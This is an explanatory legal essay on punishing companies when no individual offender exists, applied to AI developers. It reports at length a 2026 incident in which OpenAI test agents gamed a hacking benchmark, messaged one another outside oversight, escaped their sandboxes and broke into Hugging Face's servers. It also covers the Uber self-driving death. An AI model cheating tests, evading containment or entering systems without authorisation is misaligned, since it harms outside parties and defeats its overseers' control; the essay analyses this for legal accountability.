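# Punishing an AI developer when no individual culprit can be named

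## How a company can be guilty of a crime

Corporate criminal liability is a company's own responsibility for a crime, separate from that of its owners and employees. Courts in England and Wales convicted companies and other organisations more than 5,000 times in the year to September 2020, about 0.6 per cent of all convictions, according to *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), an options paper by the Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law there. Many of those convictions were for breaking environmental or trading rules, which legislators write with companies in mind. Manslaughter, fraud and hacking are harder to apply to companies because those offences were designed for human beings.

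Some legal systems punish a company only after tracing the crime to a particular person inside it, while others can punish the company without identifying such a person. This difference may determine whether an AI developer (a company that builds and trains AI models, whether or not it sells them) can be prosecuted at all, because many people there each make a small part of a decision. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task through many steps of its own) may also do harm that nobody ordered, as when agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026.

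### The act and the guilty mind

Most crimes consist of an act and a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. The American law professor Diamantis (2023), in *O Corpo Corporativo*, illustrates the difference with the example of someone who trips over an extension cord and is hurt. Whoever laid the cord caused the harm, but they are to blame only if they knew, or should have known, that people would walk there.

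The guilty mind comes in several grades. Intention usually means acting in order to bring about a result. Knowledge covers people who know a fact and people who deliberately avoid confirming it. Recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably going ahead. Negligence means failing to meet a required standard of care, and it often involves no thought at all. For some offences, called strict liability offences, the state need not prove any of these, and courts have readily convicted companies of them based on what employees did.

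A company has no body or mind. The lack of a body causes less trouble, since only the company can own its property or fail in a duty that the law places on it alone. Other acts count as both the employee's and the company's. When an employee drives an unsafe van on company business, both are "using" it. And if a director has a press officer issue a statement that the director knows is false, the law treats the statement as the company's, even though the press officer believed it.

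The serious obstacle is that a company has no mind. The Law Commission regards talk of a company "intending" to buy a rival as convenient shorthand, which does not supply the mental state that a criminal offence requires. Criminal law therefore needs a rule of attribution to settle whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Diamantis complains that American courts use a single rule for both the act and the mental state, and so look for the company's "body" only among its individual employees. He would add the company's systems and the combined conduct of several employees, because a company can cause harm through these too.

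### Whose acts and thoughts count

Under the identification rule, only the acts and thoughts of a company's top people count as the company's own. In the leading English case, *Tesco v Nattrass*, a Tesco supermarket advertised a special offer on washing powder when it had only full-price packs on display. The store manager, whose job was to check, had not corrected this. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the manager was too junior to represent the company's "directing mind and will", and Tesco escaped conviction. The rule makes small firms, where the owner works at the till, easier to convict than large ones. A later court recognised this unfairness when Tesco sold an age-restricted video to a child. It counted the sales assistant's knowledge as the company's, reasoning that Parliament could not have meant to convict a lone shopkeeper but acquit a supermarket chain.

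Britain has since extended corporate liability to crimes committed by less senior people. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, a company commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority, according to Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that a manager's real influence over decisions counts for more than their job title, and that a compliance programme is no defence. Prosecutors must still find a manager who committed the crime.

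American federal courts ordinarily apply vicarious corporate liability, under which a company is guilty of an offence that an employee of any rank commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a junior sales representative pays a kickback to win an order, the employer is guilty too, even if its handbook forbids kickbacks and the representative mainly wanted the commission. The Supreme Court upheld a statute of this kind for railways in 1909, and lower courts turned it into a general rule. Critics object that a careful company gets no credit for its precautions, but precautions that work prevent the offence and therefore the liability. The Law Commission rejected the rule for England, judging that it was too broad and gave prosecutors too much discretion.

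The collective knowledge doctrine adds together what several employees each knew and treats the total as the company's knowledge. Suppose the head of customer relations knows that a large debtor will not pay. The finance director does not know this, but knows that the firm cannot survive without the money. The chair, who knows neither fact, announces that the firm is sound. Under the doctrine, the company knew that the announcement was false. An American appeals court accepted reasoning of this kind in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which concerned a bank's failure to report large cash withdrawals. English judges have resisted the doctrine because combining two innocent states of mind does not produce a dishonest one. The example of the chair comes from the Law Commission, which doubted that such a company could sensibly be said to have meant to deceive.

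Organisational fault places the blame in a company's procedures, supervision or culture. A courier firm that sets delivery times its drivers can't meet within the speed limit, and never checks how they meet them, is at fault in this sense whichever driver eventually hits somebody. Australia's federal criminal code has a version based on "corporate culture", but prosecutors have hardly used it, and Australia's law reform commission has recommended amending or repealing it. Company lawyers who responded to the Law Commission feared that nobody could prove a company's culture beyond reasonable doubt.

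A failure-to-prevent offence does not require proof of the company's state of mind. The company is guilty if someone acting for it commits a listed crime (the underlying offence), unless the company proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such crimes. If a building firm's agent bribes an official to win a contract, the prosecution must prove the bribe and its purpose, and the firm must then prove that its training, checks and controls were reasonable. Britain introduced this model for bribery in 2010 and for helping others evade tax in 2017. Prosecutors have used it far more than the Australian provision. Nine of the first twelve deferred prosecution agreements (deals that suspend a prosecution on conditions) that the Serious Fraud Office secured included failure to prevent bribery. The accusation is weaker, however, because the firm is accused of failing to stop a bribe rather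 than of bribery itself.

### Four levels of the individual requirement

A rule of attribution determines whose conduct counts as the company's, but not how much the prosecution must prove about that person. Under an individual requirement, the state can punish a company only if it proves that a human being committed an offence. This requirement has four levels of strength, the last of which is no requirement at all.

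- Level 1: prosecutors must charge a person alongside the company.
- Level 2: prosecutors must identify the offender but need not charge them.
- Level 3: somebody must have committed the offence, but that person may stay unknown.
- Level 4: the company can be guilty although no individual committed an offence.

A hypothetical accident shows the effect. A furniture factory dries varnish in an oven with three safeguards against explosion: a vapour alarm, an extractor fan and a switch that cuts the heat. One night all three are off, vapour builds up, and the blast kills a worker. Prosecutors consider a charge of causing death by gross negligence. In each version of this example, only the investigators' findings change.

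| What investigators find | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor switched off all three safeguards to hurry an order, and stands trial | Company can be guilty | Can be guilty | Can be guilty | Can be guilty |
| The same supervisor did it, but died before anyone could bring a charge | Cannot | Can be guilty | Can be guilty | Can be guilty |
| One of five supervisors who share a password did it, and nobody can tell which | Cannot | Cannot | Can be guilty | Can be guilty |
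| Three workers each switched off one safeguard, each believing that the other two were on | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Can be guilty |

"Can be guilty" means only that the lack of a human offender does not prevent conviction. The attribution rule must still be satisfied. Under the identification rule, the supervisor in the first row is probably too junior, so the factory may avoid conviction at every level, including the fourth. In practice, prosecutors relying on that rule also have to move up to level 2, because a court can hardly judge the seniority of an unknown person. Vicarious corporate liability can operate at level 3, since the offender can be any employee. A failure-to-prevent offence can reach level 3 at most, because it requires an underlying offence.

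Department of Justice Canada's *A Plain Language Guide* explains an amendment to the Canadian criminal code, in force since 2004, with an example in which three workers each turn off one of three safety systems. Each worker would probably escape prosecution, since none showed reckless disregard for the others' lives. The employer might not, because the amendment allows a court to combine the conduct of several people. The court would then consider whether the company should have had a system to stop employees from separately doing something dangerous, and whether not having one was a marked departure from the expected standard of care, judging partly by the practice of similar organisations.

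Level 4 fits negligence much more easily than other kinds of fault. Negligence can be a failure to take care, and a company may fail to take care because it gave nobody that job. For this reason, the Law Commission concluded that a company should be open to conviction for collective negligence even where no individual was negligent. For offences that require intention or knowledge, however, the Canadian amendment requires a senior officer to have had the guilty mind. A country can therefore apply level 4 to a fatal explosion and a much higher level to fraud.

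The Australian law professor Elise Bant has tried to close this gap. She argues that a company's intentions show in the systems it adopts, including automated ones, much as a traveller's intentions show in the map they follow. If a firm produces its advertising from figures it knows to be unreliable, and nobody checks the result, a jury could infer that the firm meant to mislead. The Law Commission found the idea attractive, partly because courts already infer human intentions from conduct, and partly because it would cover decisions that a company hands over to machines. But it objected that courts would be inferring something like a corporate goal rather than a state of mind, and that running a system rarely proves the specific knowledge that most offences require. It suggested trying the approach on particular new offences first.

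Level 1 has lost support. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, oversees a treaty against bribing foreign officials. Since 2009 it has recommended that a company's liability not depend on anyone being prosecuted or convicted (OECD, *The Liability of Legal Persons for Foreign Bribery*, 2016). Brazil dropped its level 1 rule, called double imputation, after a Supreme Court ruling in 2013 (Silva, *Responsabilidade Penal das Pessoas Jurídicas*, 2020).

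### Punishment and compensation

A company that causes harm may face four kinds of legal consequence, which people often confuse. Criminal punishment follows a conviction, usually takes the form of a fine, and expresses blame. An administrative fine comes from a regulator, outside the criminal courts. A civil penalty also goes to the state, but a public authority has to ask a civil court to impose it. Damages go to the victim and are meant to compensate for the loss.

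Victims of carelessness have never had to name the employee at fault to win damages. They can sue the company, which pays for what its staff did in their jobs. In one English case, the owners of a school boarding house had to compensate children whom the warden had sexually abused, although nobody suggested that the owners were at fault. English judges justify making the employer pay partly on the grounds that it can usually pay or insure, and that it created the risk by giving the employee the work. Civil penalties have generally not required a named person either.

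Countries differ in whose conduct can expose a company to an administrative fine. Britain's competition regulator can fine a company up to ten per cent of its worldwide revenue for what an ordinary employee did. German law allows fines on companies if leading managers committed offences or culpably failed to prevent those of employees, as the criminal law scholar Weigend explains in *Forms of Robot Liability*. A country that avoids criminal punishment for companies may therefore still require individual fault. Among the 41 states that had joined the bribery treaty by 2016, the OECD counted 27 with criminal liability for companies and 11 with some non-criminal form.

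A victim can get damages without a conviction, but a conviction also carries public blame, and in Britain it can shut a company out of public contracts. Canadian courts can also put a company on probation and order it to change its procedures. Opponents answer that a company has no conscience and so cannot feel blame, and that the fine falls on shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong. The English lawyer C. R. N. Winn replied in 1929 that shareholders do not go to prison or pay the fine themselves, and the Law Commission adds that they take the profits of good management and accept the risk of bad. Weigend thinks the theoretical dispute cannot be resolved and leaves the choice to policy. He notes that a society might accept some of the risk from machines that act unpredictably and rely on insurance to compensate victims.

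### Many hands and responsibility gaps

AI development tends to produce diffuse harm, meaning harm that results from many people's partial decisions, none of which is a crime by itself. At a large AI developer, separate teams may choose the training data, train the model, test it for dangerous abilities and build the safeguards around it, while executives decide on release. Suppose the testers see a model probing a network it should have left alone, but rate the problem as minor because they expect the safeguards to catch it. Because the testers reported nothing serious about the model itself, the safeguards team has tuned its alarms to catch human misuse. The executives read two reassuring summaries. As in the varnish oven example, each of the three relies on the other two.

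The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson still wanted to hold individual officials to account for their own contributions, and he distrusted blaming the institution instead. Criminal law cannot easily do the same, because a contribution can be open to moral criticism and still fall far short of an offence, as with the worker who turned off one alarm.

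Learning machines make it hard to assign responsibility even with a complete record of what everyone did. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of such a machine cannot fully predict or control its behaviour, so the usual grounds for holding them responsible for it fall away. He called this the responsibility gap. Weigend recounts the case of a drone being trained to stay inside a circle. Whenever it strayed out, somebody switched it off and carried it back in, and the drone learned to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge. The training method produced this behaviour, but nobody on the team had chosen it. Somebody did choose to put an unpredictable machine into use, and Weigend accepts that this choice may be a ground for liability. But he does not think it clear that the liability should be criminal, and he would punish a company only if it was at least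 negligent in programming, testing or supervising the machine.

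## The Hugging Face break-in: OpenAI's agents and American hacking law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. American hacking law punishes people who enter computers without permission, and vicarious corporate liability extends the punishment to their employers. Neither rule obviously covers a company whose software broke in without its staff knowing.

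### The July break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find weaknesses in software and use them to break in. They ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had tried to block their internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to learn what the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

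No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they found a way to message one another through an internal service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and around 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. It concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was marked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for the answers.

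The agents reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut it off. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, counted more than 17,000 recorded events and attributed them to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not yet know whose model the system used. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement agencies.

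OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the activity to the break-in. In a public notice on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were involved. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the break-in only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew of it. Hugging Face eventually found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not touched any other models or datasets that customers use.

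Other developers soon reported similar incidents. According to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, hacked three organisations during testing, a Meta model hacked one company after a configuration error, and Google made a comparable disclosure. Anthropic's own count had risen to four by September (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents (Ruberry, *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*, 2026).

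### Who decided what

Almost everything publicly known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators studied the agents' behaviour in July, but their remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI's technical report identifies who made the main decisions only by role or team, or simply as the company.

| Date in 2026 | Decision or event | Who, in OpenAI's account |
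|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | Run ExploitGym without the filters that stop public models from pursuing dangerous hacking | OpenAI |
| Before the tests | Give agents a shared login to a software service that could itself reach the internet | OpenAI |
| Late May | Notice an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | "An internal team" |
| 27 June | Let the test continue after an alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call response staff |
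| 5 and 6 July | Take the service offline, withdraw the shared login and block the known weaknesses | Incident responders and the security team |
| 7 July | Restart the hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 20 July | Block ExploitGym from running at all | OpenAI |

The three groups that saw warning signs each saw different ones. The team in late May knew that agents were getting onto the internet. The on-call staff on 27 June knew that agents were using the software service to exchange messages and move through the network, but advised that the test did not need to stop. By 5 July, responders had found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. But the leaders handling that incident did not understand the significance of the message board, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days later. The next day, the agents got back onto the internet through a different weakness. OpenAI concedes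 that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

California's lawsuit against the company, filed in November, gives a harsher account of the same weeks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies, and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's report says the company learned of it from its own alert of 19 July. No court has yet resolved these differences.

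Even on California's version, these decisions look like carelessness or worse in running a test. None of them is a decision to enter Hugging Face's computers, which is the act that hacking law punishes.

### What the hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, passed in 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. Its offences apply to "whoever" does the forbidden act, and it defines a person to include a corporation, so a company can commit them. Five of its offences might fit a break-in like this one. Each sets one requirement for the access and another for the harm that follows.

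| Clause of section 1030 | Conduct | Mental state for the access | Mental state for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional | None |
| (a)(4) | Entering a computer to further a fraud and obtaining something of value | Knowing, with intent to defraud | None |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program or command that damages a computer | No access needed, but the sending must be knowing | Intentional |
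| (a)(5)(B) | Entering a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intentional | Reckless |
| (a)(5)(C) | Entering a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intentional | None |

Clause (a)(2) fits the agents' actions most closely, because they entered Hugging Face's machines and copied data. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Someone who logs into a stranger's server believing it belongs to their own firm has therefore committed no offence, even if the belief was foolish.

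The fraud clause, (a)(4), requires a person who meant to defraud someone. The agents were trying to cheat a test OpenAI had set them, and nobody at OpenAI stood to gain from being misled about the results. Clause (a)(5)(A) can apply even without access, but only where there was intent to cause damage.

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Clause (a)(5)(B) looks the most promising because it mentions recklessness, but it covers reckless damage only when the entry was intentional. Suppose a man breaks into a hospital's network to read a neighbour's file and, without caring whether he might, crashes the appointment system. He is guilty because he meant to break in. If a company carelessly lets its software escape and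 the software crashes the same system, the clause does not apply, because the company was only reckless about the entry.

Clause (a)(5)(C) requires no fault about the damage, but the access must be intentional. When Congress revised the law in 1986, it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the rules on unauthorised access. A Senate committee explained that it wanted to spare people who got in by mistake or through carelessness.

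All three parts of (a)(5) also require prosecutors to show damage, which the statute defines as an impairment of the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. Copying a file leaves the original intact, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. But it had to rebuild the machines that the agents had compromised, so prosecutors could argue that the agents caused damage.

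Victims can sue under the same Act, but they must prove one of the same offences, including its mental element. The Act also expressly rules out such suits over negligently designed software.

### The case against charging OpenAI

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today", referring to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He also doubted that rewriting the Act for AI agents would help much, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. The article attributes the difficulty to the Act's intent requirement, because no human at OpenAI directed, asked for or even suggested a break-in, and the company would say so in its defence.

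Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an AI agent might be acting intentionally, that intention would be hard to attribute to the company that built it. Vicarious corporate liability can make a company liable for its employees' offences, but an AI agent is not an employee, and no court has to treat its recorded reasoning as a state of mind.

American federal law works at level 3 of the individual requirement, where the offender may stay unknown but must exist. If OpenAI's report is accurate, investigators who reconstructed every keystroke by every OpenAI employee in June and July would still find no employee who had intentionally entered Hugging Face's computers, so the company would have no offence to answer for. Adding together what each team knew, under the collective knowledge doctrine, would establish at most an awareness of danger, which falls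 short of an intention to enter.

### Replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee"

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators at a hearing on 30 September that if the words "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, the result would "read like a criminal indictment", complete with a confession.

His substitution fits the facts well. It gives us about 700 employees who were given a test, could not solve it, broke out of the room where they were supposed to work, and spent a weekend inside another company's servers looking for help. They divided up the work and left notes for one another. While attacking Hugging Face, one of them wrote that this was "arguably unauthorized", a phrase OpenAI found in an agent's logged reasoning. Prosecutors who must prove that a defendant knew the access was unauthorised seldom have such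 strong evidence.

OpenAI would then probably be guilty along with them through vicarious corporate liability. Its best defence would be that they were not acting for its benefit, because employees who cheat on their employer's test make the results worthless to the employer. But completing the work OpenAI assigned might well be enough of a benefit.

Ohm's test therefore shows that an otherwise complete offence lacks only a human offender. Whether this is a defect in the law depends on why the law requires one. If the purpose is to protect computer owners, it should not matter to Hugging Face who or what broke in. If the purpose is to blame people for choosing to do wrong, the substitution supplies a choice that nobody at OpenAI made. Hacking law serves both purposes, which may be why lawyers who agree about the facts draw opposite conclusions.

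The test gives a different result for Anthropic. Anthropic told some of its models in their prompts that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. An employee given the same instructions could say they believed the target was a mock-up, and would then lack the knowledge that prosecutors have to prove. However, Anthropic's September assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, which weakens that excuse. A person who suspected the systems were real and deliberately avoided confirming it could still count as knowing.

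### The Morris worm and the Ninth Circuit

People who think OpenAI could be charged often point to the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He had meant it to spread quietly, but it multiplied much faster than he expected and disabled machines across the country. He was convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove that he meant to cause damage. The appeals court disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that only the access had to be intentional and that he was responsible for the unintended damage.

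The Morris case rules out two possible defences for an AI developer. A program's independence does not excuse the person who releases it, since Morris was convicted even though he never chose which machines the worm would enter. Accidental harm is not an excuse either. But Morris deliberately built his program to get into computers he had no right to use, whereas OpenAI set its agents to attack targets inside a closed test and tried to keep them there. If Morris had been studying the worm on a sealed laboratory network and it had escaped through a flaw in the network's isolation, his case would be a much closer precedent, and the court might well have acquitted him.

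A ruling from the start of August 2026 addresses who performs the act when an AI agent enters a computer. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an agent that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, but Perplexity carried on, with the agent no longer identifying itself. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and won a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the injunction. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court's view was that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the Act. Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, adds that the hard part is working out which person.

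In the Amazon case, the access could readily be attributed to the customer who had told the agent to buy something. At Hugging Face there was no customer, and the nearest humans were the staff who started the test, who had sent the agents somewhere else. The ruling can be read in OpenAI's favour, because if neither the agents nor any employee accessed Hugging Face, it is hard to say that anybody did. It can also be read against the company, because if an agent is only a tool, the entry must belong to whoever was using it, and that was OpenAI. Diamantis's proposal to treat a company's systems as part of its "body" would also attribute the entry to OpenAI. But attributing the act to OpenAI would not supply the intention, so the charge would still fail. The ruling also arose from a civil dispute about an interim order, so the court did not have to decide what happens when an agent acts against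 everybody's instructions.

### Whether the next break-in would be different

Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, told CyberScoop that the first developer whose agents hacked a stranger could say it had no idea they might, but that after "a second or third or fourth" incident nobody could. He thinks a repeat would be at least "knowing". Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, made a similar point to Tucker, using the example of a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone, but knew that it could.

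Kajunju's point is a strong argument for recklessness but a weaker one for intention. The recklessness argument may already apply to the July break-in, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and attack an internal service in June. A developer that runs a hundred tests, knowing that an agent escapes in perhaps one of them, has taken a known risk. Courts sometimes treat a person as intending a result that they know is practically certain, but one chance in a hundred is far from that. The tiger's owner would pay damages and might be convicted of a crime of recklessness, but nobody would say that the owner intended the tiger to bite a visitor. To convict a developer for taking a known risk, prosecutors would need an offence that punishes recklessly allowing unauthorised access, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not contain one.

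OpenAI found many problems by searching old records after July, so some of the intrusions may have happened before anyone had been warned. The figure of more than 100 alerted organisations therefore does not show how often developers ignored a known danger.

### Who knew what

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University who once worked for New York's attorney general, argues that experts who doubt a crime occurred are accepting a hypothetical in which no internal document shows that anyone was responsible. Marcus (2026) published her answers in *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?* on 30 September. She wants the Justice Department to subpoena OpenAI and "find out who knew what when". She points out that companies under suspicion usually say they did not mean it, and that investigators do not usually stop there. She adds that whistleblowers have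 already made allegations that could bear on the state of mind required for a crime.

Her objection doesn't refute Bailey's reading of the statute, but it shows how much that reading depends on OpenAI's account of the facts. If an engineer had watched the agents enter Hugging Face on 11 July and let them continue because the results were interesting, prosecutors could argue that a person had adopted the break-in while it was happening. Vicarious liability would make OpenAI responsible for the engineer's offence, even if nobody could tell which engineer it was. No published evidence points to such a person, and OpenAI says it discovered the attack a week later. But only OpenAI has given that date, and METR was not asked to check it.

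Teachout also recommends looking beyond federal law, because states have their own computer crime statutes with different standards of intent. New York's highest court upheld a conviction for copying Goldman Sachs's trading code, although the copying was not a federal crime. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that on 29 September a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed a civil suit against OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for an order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The California statute generally requires knowing access, a lower standard than "intentional" access but still hard to prove when the staff say they knew nothing.

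### California's civil suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided the intention problem by suing in civil court and relying on laws that do not mention hacking. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and filed a complaint with two claims in San Francisco on 16 November.

The first rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The state has to prove only that the practice was unfair or that the statements were likely to mislead the public, not that anyone at the company intended to deceive.

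The second claim is that OpenAI's way of developing models is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. People usually bring such claims over problems such as polluted water or blocked roads. Here the community is everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. According to the complaint, they should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' experiments.

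Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint describes some of the other targets as databases of widely used code, informational websites, and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. It accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by handing over little more than blog posts, material already public and redacted messages. It also calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of an "internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, which is an accusation of organisational fault, though made in a civil case.

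The defendants are OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit that controls the business), OpenAI Group PBC (which runs it) and "DOES 1-100". Californian plaintiffs commonly use "DOES" as a placeholder for people or companies whose names or roles they do not yet know. This lets the state add an executive or a contractor later if the evidence points to one, and the case can go ahead without any individual in the meantime.

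Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation for each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total would be 400,000 dollars, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading safety statement, the total would be far larger. The court orders probably matter more to the company than the penalties, since a judge could dictate how it tests its models.

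OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes his statement, which lists OpenAI's detailed reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. The reply bears more on whether the suit is fair than on whether its claims are true. If every laboratory had run into the same problem, the reply may even help Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable.

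### Criminal charges and inquiries

Hugging Face went to law enforcement in July, but the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation by 24 September, when Tucker reported on the question. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to senators that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Executive Order 14409 cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to enter computers illegally or to further other crimes. The order is aimed at criminals who use AI as a tool, a description that does not easily fit a developer whose test got out of control.

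Other public bodies have been more active. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI over its lack of oversight and safeguards (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened a congressional investigation and chaired the hearing at which Ohm spoke. He said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have also introduced a bill to make developers criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

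Boone and Xinhua covered California's suit in mid-November, and neither mentioned a criminal charge or inquiry against OpenAI or anyone who works there. Zweiback regards the decision whether to prosecute as a matter of prosecutorial discretion, in which the department would consider whether to make an example of the company. Masnick quotes a suggestion from the news site TechCrunch that prosecutors might be more eager to act if the agents had come from a Chinese developer or had disrupted critical infrastructure.

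## The Uber test-car death in Arizona: the driver charged, the company not

In the Hugging Face case, nobody has publicly identified a human offender. Prosecutors did identify one after an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software failed, pleaded guilty to a crime in 2023. Prosecutors had cleared Uber in 2019, although federal investigators later traced the death partly to how the company ran its tests.

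### The crash

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a point with no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with self-driving software was approaching at about 45 miles per hour, the speed limit there. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

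| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement and the car's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
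| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gently |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it assigned a new type. As Herzberg crossed the road, the software repeatedly treated her as an object that had just appeared. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to watch for them.

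Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Whenever only hard braking could prevent a collision, the software waited a second before acting, and the driver got no warning during that second. If the collision was by then unavoidable, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

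The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

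### The driver and the company

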